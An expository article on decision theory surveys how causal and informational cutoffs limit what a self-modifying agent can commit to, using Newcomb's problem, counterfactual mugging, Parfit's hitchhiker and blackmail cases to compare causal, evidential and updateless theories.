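# Causal and informational cutoffs on what a self-modifying agent can commit to

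## Self-modification, commitment and the two cutoffs

In decision theory, a self-modifying agent is one that can change how it makes choices or build a successor to choose in its place. Such an agent can commit now to how it will act later, and often has good reason to, because others treat it according to what they expect it to do. But by the time it modifies itself, others may already have made their predictions or commitments, and the agent may already know facts that make a given commitment look pointless. Decision theorists largely agree that an agent can gain by committing early, but they disagree about how far either obstacle should limit what it commits to.

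### Why an agent might bind itself

In the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a traveller without cash asks a stranger for a lift and promises to pay on arrival. Nobody will enforce the promise, and once she arrives she needs nothing more from the driver. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which the traveller is dying in the desert. She loses the equivalent of $1,000,000 if the driver leaves her there, and she can get a ride only by agreeing to pay $1,000 from a cash machine in town. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy.

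A traveller who cares only about her own money has no reason to pay once she is in town. If she can foresee this, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will very probably leave without her. Suppose the driver misjudges 1% of the travellers who would pay and 1% of those who would not. A traveller who would pay then expects to lose about $11,000, mostly because of the small chance that the driver wrongly disbelieves her, while one who would not pay expects to lose $990,000. The traveller would therefore gain a great deal by making sure, while she is still in the desert, that she will pay later.

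She might do this with a contract. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes such a contract for a different puzzle, in which the agent agrees with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it later refuses to hand over $100. Or she might do it by changing herself. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls this "binding", a term borrowed from the philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Binding turns the agent's future self into something like an automaton, which carries out the earlier plan without reconsidering it. As Schwarz points out, game theory is full of rational agents who end up badly off because they cannot make credible threats or assurances, and the ability to bind themselves might help them.

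On Schwarz's account, the later act is not a choice at all, because the traveller who has bound herself to pay made her only decision in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares object that binding takes foresight and can use up resources. They would rather have a theory on which the agent simply acts, when the time comes, as it would have bound itself to act. An agent that never had the chance to bind itself has missed its opportunity on Schwarz's account, but on the theory Yudkowsky and Soares prefer it loses nothing, because it can still act the same way.

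### Acts, policies and the theories that rank them

An act is one thing the agent can do in its current situation, such as paying the driver. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. "Pay if I find myself in town" is one line of a policy, and a complete policy also has a line for everything else the traveller might see. An agent with two possible observations, and two acts available after each, has four policies to choose from.

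The main theories all tell the agent to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Leaving out the agent's observations for simplicity, the value of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*) · U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, U(*o*) is the utility of an outcome, and P(*a* ↪ *o*) is the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent did *a*. Almost the whole dispute lies in that "if". An agent will perform only one of its possible acts, so to compare them it has to imagine a world in which it does something else, and the theories differ over how much of the world should change along with the act.

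Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. One standard way to make this precise uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. To evaluate an option, the agent cuts every arrow leading into its act, sets the act to that option, and follows the arrows leading out, while everything upstream of the act stays as it was.

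Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act whose expected outcome is best given that the agent takes it. Here P(*a* ↪ *o*) is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act. Learning of the act can change the probability of anything that correlates with the act, whether or not the act causes it.

In everyday choices the two theories agree, because acts usually correlate only with what they cause. They part in cases like the smoking lesion, a philosophers' fiction in which smoking does not cause cancer but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Someone who follows CDT smokes if she enjoys it, since smoking cannot give her the lesion. Someone who follows EDT in its simplest form abstains, since smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. (Some defenders of EDT reply that she can already feel her own craving, so that the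 act itself tells her nothing new.)

In these forms, CDT and EDT both have the agent take account of everything it has observed before it compares its acts. An updateless agent instead chooses the policy with the highest value on a prior, a set of probabilities that does not yet take its observations into account, and then performs the act that policy assigns to what it has in fact seen. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an agent choosing among policies can always pick the one that responds to each observation exactly as an ordinary agent, which updates first, would, while an ordinary agent cannot always imitate the best policy. This is an advantage when agents are judged before they have observed anything. It is much less clear whether it still counts for an agent that already knows which branch it is on.

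Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, combines policy choice with the idea that an agent should choose as if it set the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) shares this idea, which they explain with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to display 7336, but nobody who understands arithmetic would imagine one sound calculator giving a different answer while the other stayed the same. An agent and a good predictor's model of it are related in roughly the same way. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) says that an agent imagining an act revises a great deal of the world under EDT, very little under CDT, and something in between under FDT.

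The two ideas in UDT can be separated. Soares and Fallenstein describe an updateless variant of CDT, which compares whole policies but counts only their causal effects. Much confusion about self-modification comes from taking "updateless" as a name for both ideas together.

### The successor an agent would choose

A decision theory applies to every choice an agent faces, including the choice of which decision procedure to have. An agent that applies its theory to this choice may end up with a different theory. For example, a CDT agent in Parfit's desert that could rewrite itself before speaking to the driver would become an agent that pays, because the change would cause the driver to believe its promise. An EDT agent would make the same change, because learning that it had done so would be good news. Without the change, either agent would keep its money on reaching town, so the driver would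 probably not believe its promise and would leave it in the desert.

In the literature, Son-of-CDT is the decision procedure that a causal agent would choose to turn itself into, and Son-of-EDT is the one that an evidential agent would choose. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) describes this change as a meta-commitment. The agent cannot list in advance every problem it will meet, so it resolves to act in each one as it would have wanted to commit to acting if it had known about that problem when it modified itself.

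Such a successor closely resembles an updateless agent in that it follows a policy chosen in advance and does not reconsider after an unwelcome observation. But an ordinary agent chose that policy at a particular moment, with the beliefs and causal position it had then, and the resemblance to UDT holds only for what comes after that moment. The Arbital article *Son of CDT* jokes that the moment at which the CDT agent wrote the successor's code has "magical significance" for the successor. Any further agents the successor builds keep the same special moment.

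### Three times and two limits

To see what a self-modifying agent can achieve, one has to keep track of when three things happen.

Modification time is when the agent rewrites its decision procedure or builds its successor. Reading time is when a predictor or threatener gets the information about the agent that it will act on. A predictor here is any being that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. Many of the sources call it Omega and stipulate that it is honest and almost never wrong. Learning time is when the agent learns the fact that matters to the case, such as how a coin landed.

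The causal cutoff is the limit set by events that the modification cannot cause, above all readings and commitments made before it. A reading happens when the predictor gets its information, even if the predictor uses that information much later. Arbital's entry gives two cases. If Omega examines the successor, the modification can affect what Omega finds. If Omega examined the original CDT agent and worked out which successor that agent would write, the reading came before the modification, even though the forecast is about the successor.

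The informational cutoff is the limit set by what the agent already knows when it modifies itself, because it weighs policies by its credences (degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities) at that time. It applies whenever the agent learns something before modifying itself. Here too, it doesn't matter when the event itself happened. A coin may have landed an hour ago, but an agent that hasn't heard the result still gives both outcomes their full weight and can see a reason to commit for the sake of either. Once it knows the coin landed tails, it sees no value in a commitment that would help only if the coin had landed heads. *Disentangling four motivations* concludes more generally that becoming Son-of-X gives an agent no reason to ignore any fact it started out knowing.

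With the modification as the fixed point on the timeline, the other two times can fall on either side of it.

| Order of events | Causal cutoff | Informational cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Modification, then reading and learning | not in play | not in play |
| Reading, then modification, then learning | in play | not in play |
| Learning, then modification, then reading | not in play | in play |
| Reading and learning, then modification | in play | in play |

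The two cutoffs are easy to confuse because an agent that meets either one seems to have acted too late, and because in many of the stories a predictor announces that it has made its forecast and immediately reveals the result. A homeowner's dealings with insurers show how the cutoffs differ. Suppose an insurer decided last week, after an inspection, which houses it will cover this winter. The owner has no idea whether her house will burn, but her problem is causal, because fitting smoke alarms today cannot change the insurer's decision. Now suppose instead that the winter is over, the house is still standing, and an insurer offers her backdated cover for the past few months. Her signature would still bring the contract into force, but her problem, if it is one, lies in what she believes, because she knows there was no fire and so has no reason to sign.

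The informational cutoff is also gradual, unlike the causal one. An agent that is nearly sure of tails still gives heads a little probability, so a large enough prize on heads could still lead it to commit. But once the predictor has taken its reading, the modification cannot affect that reading at all, however unsure the agent is about what the predictor found.

None of this determines whether an agent should respect either cutoff. The cutoffs are points in time, and decision theories differ on what they imply for an agent. For example, an evidential agent may treat its own modification as evidence about an earlier reading.

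### Three test cases

Counterfactual mugging comes from Nesov's 2009 post. Omega tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin and asks for $100 because the coin came up tails. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Omega is completely trustworthy, the agent's answer has no other consequences, and the two will never meet again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so the agent cannot reason that it collected the prize in a parallel world.

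In this original form, the agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it cannot commit itself beforehand. Nesov does not specify when Omega obtains its information about the agent. In variants with a self-modifying agent, the modification can come before or after the agent learns of the coin toss, and before or after Omega obtains its information.

A commenter on Nesov's post points to an earlier version of the idea, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007. Josh von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley, devised the case. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a penny to a beggar, had they met one instead.

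The physicist William Newcomb formulated Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). An agent may take two boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy puts the million in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only box B. The predictor then leaves, and the agent learns what box B holds only after choosing.

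Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gary Drescher (2006) with a second version, in which box B is transparent too. The agent now sees what the predictor did before it chooses, which moves the learning time to before the act. An agent might plan to take one box if it sees the million and both boxes if it does not, and then either forecast would come true. The standard rule, as worded in Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, removes this ambiguity by having Omega fill box B if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box "when faced with a visibly full Box B". The forecast thus concerns a situation that may never arise, much as in Nesov's puzzle. According to *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an evidential agent can commit itself in this version only if, before it learns what the boxes contain, it fully understands the setup and has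 an opportunity to bind itself.

The extortion case is Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail, which they wrote with artificial agents in mind. A wealthy AI system trades on the stock market. An honest researcher who is very good at predicting how such systems behave gets hold of its source code and builds a computer virus that would crash the market, costing the researcher and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the system can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million within that time. The researcher is highly risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure that the system will pay.

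Their second version, Retro Blackmail, changes the timing. The researcher now has a copy of the system's original source code, and the system can rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this and has to allow for it in the forecast. So the researcher reads the code before the system modifies itself, but any threat would come afterward, and the system does not yet know whether it will receive one.

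## The causal view: both cutoffs bind

A causal agent should judge rewriting itself by its effects, as it would any other act, and choose the rewrite with the best effects. Which rewrite is best depends on when the agent chooses. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a causal agent at time *t* should turn itself into an agent that forever after does what would have been best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at *t*. A causal counterfactual is the imagined world in which CDT evaluates an act.

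### The rule for the successor

The formula for the value of an act carries over to policies once the time *t* appears in it. A causal agent scores each policy π that it could adopt at *t* by

EUₜ(π) = Σ Pₜ(π ↪ₜ *o*) · U(*o*),

and its successor follows the policy with the highest score. Pₜ stands for the agent's credences at *t*. The expression π ↪ₜ *o* means that *o* would come about if the agent adopted π at *t* and everything beyond the causal reach of that step stayed the same. In practice the agent installs the scoring rule itself, as a meta-commitment that covers problems it cannot foresee. When the successor meets a problem later on, it works out which policy would have scored best at *t* and does what that policy assigns to its present observations.

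The causal cutoff comes from the subscript on the arrow. Let *R* be any event that the modification cannot cause, such as a forecast made last week. Then Pₜ(π ↪ₜ *R*) = Pₜ(*R*) for every policy π. The agent may not know what the forecast was, but it gives a favourable one the same probability whichever policy it is considering, so it never counts a favourable forecast as a benefit of choosing a particular policy.

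The informational cutoff comes from the subscript on the probability. Suppose a homeowner thinks in autumn that her house has a 1% chance of burning down over the winter. An insurer will pay her $200,000 after a fire, but only if it judges that she would pay a $500 bill in spring if there were no fire. As long as the insurer makes its judgement after she commits, committing to pay is worth 0.01 × $200,000 − 0.99 × $500 = $1,505 to her. If she first gets the chance to commit in spring, when she can see the house standing, she assigns a winter fire probability zero under every policy. Committing is then worth −$500, even if the insurer has yet to judge her.

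What the successor learns after *t* has no such effect. A homeowner who bound herself in autumn still pays in spring, although paying then gains her nothing. Her successor keeps ranking policies with the old weights of 1% and 99%, and uses the news only to see which line of the chosen policy applies.

The informational cutoff applies to any agent that ranks policies by its present credences, whether or not the agent reasons causally. This is why an updateless variant of CDT can escape the informational cutoff and still face the causal one.

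### Modifying before and after the copy

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the causal cutoff with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A deterministic causal agent that cares only about its own payoff will play this game against an exact copy of itself. At *t* = 1 the agent can modify itself. At *t* = 2 somebody copies it. At *t* = 3 the original and the copy can each modify themselves, and at *t* = 4 they play.

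At *t* = 1, whatever program the agent gives itself will end up in both players. If it leaves itself alone, both will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2. It would most like to defect against a copy that cooperates, but it can't, because the copy will have the same program and inputs. So it rewrites itself to cooperate.

Now suppose the agent missed this chance and reaches *t* = 3 unmodified. The copy already exists, and the agent can't change the copy's program by modifying itself. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the copy will cooperate. If the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, it expects 2*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 2*p*. If it leaves itself alone and defects, it expects 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever *p* is, so the agent turns down the modification it would have welcomed at *t* = 1.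 The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

A modification at *t* = 1 would have reached both players, but at *t* = 3 it reaches only one. The informational cutoff isn't involved, because the agent knew from the start that the copying would happen and has learned nothing since about what the copy will do. Its preferences haven't changed either.

Soares and Fallenstein use "optimization target" to mean an agent's preferences together with its way of constructing counterfactuals. An agent that sticks with CDT keeps its preferences but constructs a new causal counterfactual each time it chooses, so its optimization target drifts. Judged from *t* = 1, the drift lowers the agent's payoff by one unit, and the agent would give up any smaller amount to prevent it.

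This is why the successor has to keep the old standard. If the agent only planned at *t* = 1 to cooperate and kept following CDT, it would reconsider at *t* = 3 and drop the plan.

Soares and Fallenstein think the agent goes wrong at *t* = 3. Two identical deterministic programs cannot choose differently, yet the causal calculation gives weight to outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. Both authors agree with the causal theorist that an outside programmer who could modify only one of the players after the copying, and who wanted that player to do well, should make it defect. A causal theorist could say that the agent at *t* = 3 is in the same position as this programmer when it modifies its own program. Soares and Fallenstein would answer that the agent's decision, unlike the programmer's, is duplicated, so if the agent modifies itself, the copy will too.

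The successor therefore does well in problems of this kind that begin after *t* and badly in those that began earlier. Soares and Fallenstein think this matters because anyone with the agent's original source code can put the agent in a problem that began in its past, as the researcher does in Retro Blackmail.

### Has the agent changed its mind?

A causal agent looks confused if it pays to stop its later self from following CDT, the theory it follows now, but it can do so without reversing any preference. Yudkowsky (2010), a critic of CDT, gives this good reply on its behalf in *Timeless Decision Theory*. The agent is usually compared to Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that the Sirens will change what he wants. The causal agent expects no such change. Both before and during Newcomb's problem, it prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and $1,000 to nothing. Committing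 early to one box costs it $1,000 and also causes the predictor to fill box B, while taking one box later costs $1,000 and causes nothing else. Because the effects differ, the agent can want the early option and reject the late one. The same reply covers the copying example.

Yudkowsky would rather compare the agents' payoffs. If the predictor is just as good at forecasting people who decide on the spot, one-boxers of both kinds get the million, and paying to decide early gains an agent nothing. A causal theorist will object that only those who commit early cause themselves to get the million.

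Yudkowsky answers with a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. The subjects in a trial each drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will later receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets an extra $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. After drinking, an evidential agent will eat chocolate, because that choice is evidence that it drank the chocolate soda. Before drinking, though, it would rather commit to vanilla, since a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda it will get. It might protest that the two decisions are consistent because they provide different evidence. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who rejects this excuse should also reject the causal agent's excuse that its two decisions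 have different effects.

The parallel is fair, but a causal theorist can resist it, since CDT's central claim is that effects matter to choice in a way that news does not. Yudkowsky admits at this stage that he has not yet made the case for judging by outcomes alone.

Some causal theorists accept the inconsistency. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and James Joyce, who hold that rational choice can be inconsistent over time. (Joyce said so in conversation in 2015.) In *The Newcomb Problem* (2004), Burgess argues that the figures favouring one box rest on evidence that is only hypothetical while the agent is deliberating, whereas conventional expected outcomes use only the evidence she has. According to Weber (2016), Burgess defends two-boxing by separating the moment when the agent reaches a conclusion about what the box contains from a later one when she might still revise her decision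 and take the other box as well. If the two moments call for separate assessments, she can be right to commit early to one box and, if she did not, right to take both.

### Useful dispositions and rational acts

A broader defence separates whether a disposition is worth having from whether the acts it produces are rational. Yudkowsky quotes the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who drew a similar lesson from Newcomb's problem in 1978. If a good predictor rewards people for being predictably irrational, irrational people will get rich, but their wealth doesn't show that they chose well.

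A predictor could reward any disposition. In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence monitors the agent's thoughts and will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. Picking the same box for any other reason won't save her. An agent able to rewrite itself would add an exception to its code covering one hour of one day, and Yudkowsky agrees that this would not count against maximising expected utility. So a theory can be sound even if an agent following it should sometimes replace it.

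Yudkowsky preserves the objection to CDT by restricting it to fair problems, in which all agents that make the same decision get the same payoff, however they reach that decision. The Alphabetical Box is not fair in this sense, but Newcomb's problem is, because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take.

A causal theorist can grant all this and still ask why it bears on what to do now. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who will never face a similar choice again. He thinks she should obviously pay. Blackmailers may tend to leave alone people who wouldn't pay, but one has already approached her, and she cannot change that. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

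Schwarz also questions whether agents that refuse do better. Among people who receive the threat, those who pay do better than those who refuse. Refusers may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer threats, but he regards that as the answer to an engineer's question about which agent to build. That answer also depends on the environment, since someone might punish agents for following FDT.

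The engineer may not need a new decision rule. Schwarz suggests changing what the agent cares about instead. Suppose that, in the copying example, the agent valued the copy's payoff as much as its own. Against a copy that cooperates, cooperating would then be worth 4 and defecting 3. Against a copy that defects, cooperating would be worth 3 and defecting 2. An ordinary causal agent with these values cooperates at *t* = 4 and has no wish to change itself at *t* = 3. The selfish agent at *t* = 1 could therefore secure its payoff of 2 by rewriting its values and keeping CDT. Schwarz says, though, that his more caring agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, which doesn't trouble him because he thinks such situations practically never arise.

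### Plans and the acts that carry them out

Should a causal agent expect its later choices to fit the plan it would have chosen at the start? In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers Newcomb Insurance, a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The agent can take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box, which is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before seeing what the opaque box holds, the agent has to bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The agent is almost certain that the prediction was right.

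| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on the predictor | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet against | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet on the predictor | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet against | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, the agent should clearly bet on the predictor. Knowing this in advance, it should take one box if confident that the predictor expected one ($125 rather than $25), and both if confident that the predictor expected both ($25 rather than −$75). Yet for each of these plans, another plan pays more whatever the predictor expected. Taking both boxes and betting against the predictor pays $50 more than taking one box and betting on it, and taking one box and betting against the predictor pays $50 more than taking both and betting on it. The agent's desires never change, and it receives no outside news between the two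 choices.

Schwarz replies that the better plan was never among the agent's options. The agent controls only one act at each stage, and it should treat its other acts as it would treat somebody else's. Two selfish players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would both gain if both cooperated, but that gives neither a reason to cooperate, because neither can bring about the joint change. Ranking whole plans assumes that the agent controls all its acts at once, but it performs them one at a time. So Schwarz doubts that rationality requires dynamic consistency, the principle that a plan is rational to choose exactly when it is rational to carry out step by step.

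Binding can even do harm. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz adds the option of tossing a coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee a decision to toss the coin but not how the coin will land. The only whole plan a causal agent could rationally settle on is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor, which is worth $75 on average. If it makes its choices one at a time, it can take the single box and then bet on the predictor, for $125. The power to bind its later choice would leave the agent poorer because the predictor would be less likely to have put money in the box.

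These failures depend on Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, in which the agent considers only options that still look best on the assumption that it will choose them, and then picks the best of those. On a more permissive version, the agent may pick any of those options. Schwarz proves, with a few further assumptions, that this more permissive agent can rationally carry out any plan that was rational to choose, except in some odd cases where it cannot foresee its own later choices.

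Newcomb Insurance also differs from the copying example in that its agent's plan affects the world only through the acts that carry it out. In the copying example, a program installed at *t* = 1 goes into the copy before anybody plays, so at *t* = 1 the agent controls what both players will do. Schwarz's argument helps to explain why the agent should choose differently once it has lost that control, but the loss still leaves the agent worse off, and a causal agent that sees it coming has good reason to prevent it.

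### A theory that advises its own replacement

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct theory of choice to endorse its own use, or to be "self-recommending," as philosophers call it. CDT is not self-recommending, and they think a theory that advises its followers to abandon it as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the standard of rational choice. They ask the reader to imagine hiding decision theory textbooks from loved ones so that they don't adopt the correct theory and do worse.

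The Alphabetical Box shows that a theory need not recommend itself in every situation. Nor is self-recommendation enough to make a theory good. Yudkowsky describes an agent so proud of its causal reasoning that no reward could persuade it to change, so its satisfaction with its own theory is trivial.

Son-of-CDT judges every later modification by the standard of time *t*. Its policy is already the best available by that standard, so it has no reason to replace itself. But *t* is just when the rewrite happened to take place. If one causal agent modified itself on Monday and an otherwise identical agent did so on Friday, they could permanently disagree about how to respond to a forecast made on Wednesday, and each would endorse its own way of choosing.

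Soares and Fallenstein also object to what causal agents would turn themselves into. They argue that CDT's flaws wouldn't matter if causal agents replaced themselves with something satisfactory, because agents able to modify themselves would end up with good decision procedures anyway. But a causal agent fixes only the problems that lie ahead of it and resists changes aimed at those that have already begun.

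Perhaps the agent's circumstances are to blame, as Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne say about a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth its size in utility, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up 9 worse off than if she had refused every one. If she could bind herself, she would commit to taking some finite number of pieces. The case involves no predictor, and evidential agents face the same trouble as causal ones.

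Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, uses the name Binding Principle for the general idea that bad results do not count against a theory if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. This would excuse the causal agent that reaches *t* = 3 without an earlier chance to modify itself. But Meacham points out that it does not excuse the agent when a predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, because even a causal agent that can bind itself will then take both boxes and get $1,000. He ultimately rejects the principle altogether.

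To defend the agent that defects against its copy, a causal theorist has to assume that a choice should be judged by what it brings about from the agent's present position. The theorist must hold to this even though the agent knows that it and its copy will both get 1, and would earlier have paid to prevent it. Critics have to assume that an agent that reliably ends up with more in a fair problem has chosen better, and that a problem can be fair when its payoffs depend on forecasts. They need these assumptions to get from "it was rational to commit" to "it is rational to act as if one had committed".

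Schwarz blocks that step by separating the choice of an act from the design of an agent. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* dismisses a similar separation as an attempt to win by definition. This objection has some merit, but Yudkowsky and Soares do something similar when they reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory of choice would endorse.

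## The evidential view: only what is already known binds

An evidential agent chooses how to rewrite itself by comparing the outcomes it would expect if it learned that it had adopted each policy. It can't change a forecast that a predictor made about it last week, but its decision to adopt a policy may be evidence of what the forecast was. It may therefore still have reason to commit after the forecast is made, unless what it already knows removes that reason.

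### The term that differs

At time *t*, an evidential agent gives each policy π the score

EVₜ(π) = Σ Pₜ(*o* | π) · U(*o*),

where Pₜ(*o* | π) is the probability of the outcome *o* on the condition that the agent adopts π. Its successor keeps using this score, with the credences of time *t*, just as a causal agent's successor keeps using the causal one.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, trace the disagreement between the theories to a hidden state, meaning facts the agent cannot see that may influence both its choice and its payoff. They do this for single acts, and it carries over to policies. Let *r* be a possible result of an earlier reading, and let V(π, *r*) be the utility the agent expects if it adopts π and the reading came out as *r*. If nothing else outside the agent's causal reach matters, the two scores are

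causal: EUₜ(π) = Σ Pₜ(*r*) · V(π, *r*)

evidential: EVₜ(π) = Σ Pₜ(*r* | π) · V(π, *r*).

Both agents agree about what each policy would bring them after each reading. They differ only in the weight they put on *r*, because only the evidential agent lets the policy it is considering change its estimate of what the reading was.

The homeowner can again commit in autumn to paying a $500 bill in spring if her house has not burned down, but this time the insurer judged her a week before she could commit, and she doesn't know its verdict. She believes that it approved 90% of the owners who go on to commit and 20% of those who don't. If she reasons evidentially, committing is worth 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.2) × $200,000 − 0.99 × $500 = $905 to her. If she reasons causally, her chance of having been approved is the same whether or not she commits, so committing only adds the bill's expected cost of $495.

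Everitt and colleagues also study agents that act and observe repeatedly. They find two natural ways to extend EDT to this setting and only one way to extend CDT. An evidential agent can treat either its next act alone or its whole future policy as evidence. Self-modification calls for the second, because an agent that adopts a policy settles all its later acts at once, and the acts planned for spring may be what the insurer was trying to predict.

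### The second chance to cooperate

In Soares and Fallenstein's copying example, a causal agent that reaches *t* = 3 unmodified refuses to make itself cooperate, because its copy already exists. An evidential agent in the same position expects its copy to make the same choice it does, so it values adopting cooperation at 2 and adopting defection at 1, and adopts cooperation. Soares and Fallenstein also think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent that makes the same choice only 90% of the time. An evidential agent would do so, since cooperating is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.2.

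MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw a similar game as a graph in which one piece of source code has arrows to both players' policies. When a causal agent imagines changing its policy, it cuts the arrow from the code to that policy, so it learns nothing about its twin from the change. An evidential agent leaves the arrow in place, so its own policy is evidence about the code and, through the code, about its twin.

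The evidential agent doesn't need the rewrite, though. If it didn't rewrite itself at *t* = 3, it would cooperate at *t* = 4 anyway, because cooperating would still be good evidence about its copy. An evidential agent gains from binding itself only when it would otherwise change course later, usually because it learns something in between.

### What conditioning cannot restore

Let H be the proposition that the homeowner's house burned down over the winter. By the definition of conditional probability,

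Pₜ(H | π) = Pₜ(H and π) / Pₜ(π).

The numerator can never exceed Pₜ(H). If she doubts H, adopting an unusual policy might raise its probability a good deal. But if Pₜ(H) is zero, the fraction is zero for every policy she has any chance of adopting. An evidential owner who first gets the chance to commit in spring, when she can see the house standing, therefore has no more reason to do so than a causal owner.

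She is choosing a whole policy, but this makes no difference. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent does not behave updatelessly if it selects policies while still conditioning on its observations.

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* brings the two limits together in a version of counterfactual mugging. Omega approaches an agent that has already turned itself into its successor, but says that it made its prediction before the change. Son-of-CDT refuses to pay, since the change cannot have caused the prediction. Son-of-EDT can still reason its way to paying, because the change was evidence about what Omega had predicted. Both successors come from agents that changed before they heard how the coin fell. Had Omega announced tails first, neither agent would have had a reason to become something that pays. (An evidential agent might pay even then if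 it believed that a world where the coin landed heads really exists and cared what happened there. But such an agent never gave that world zero probability.)

A defender of EDT may see nothing wrong with letting what an agent already knows limit what it can commit to. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues that an agent should take the best available act given everything it has learned. Committing to a policy can be such an act while the agent still has the chance. But an agent that learns how a coin fell without having committed has no reason to decide as though it were still ignorant, since the world in which the coin fell the other way "simply doesn't exist".

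The same post tests this view on a case from Briggs (2010), in which following it guarantees a loss. On Sunday, scientists toss a fair coin and offer Beauty a bet that wins about $15 on heads and loses about $15 on tails. They then put her to sleep and wake her once on heads and twice on tails. She cannot tell which waking it is, and each time they offer her a second bet that loses about $20 on heads and wins about $5 on tails. Each bet includes a few extra cents to make it slightly attractive when it is offered.

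Suppose Beauty thinks on waking that tails is twice as likely as heads, because tails means two wakings. She also reasons evidentially that if she accepts once, she accepts every time. The second bet then offers a two-thirds chance of winning $10 in total and a one-third chance of losing $20, so it breaks even on average before the sweetener is added. If she takes every bet, she loses about $5 however the coin landed. On Sunday she expected the second bet to lose about $5, so she would have committed to refusing it. The informational cutoff can therefore matter even when the agent has ruled nothing out, because a shift in its credences is enough to change which commitments it wants. The post's defence is that Beauty should commit on Sunday if she can, but makes no mistake by accepting the second bet on waking if she can't. Anyone who thinks a guaranteed loss proves irrationality will find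 this too lenient.

### The best moment to change

The date on which an agent modifies itself can also make a permanent difference for evidential agents. Suppose two otherwise identical agents modify themselves, one on Monday and the other on Friday, and both learn on Wednesday that a coin landed tails. The Monday agent's successor may still make sacrifices for the sake of the case where the coin landed heads, while the Friday agent's successor will not. If the Wednesday event were instead a forecast, the successors of two causal agents could respond to it differently. The successors of the evidential agents need not, as long as modifying on Friday is just as good evidence about the forecast as modifying on Monday.

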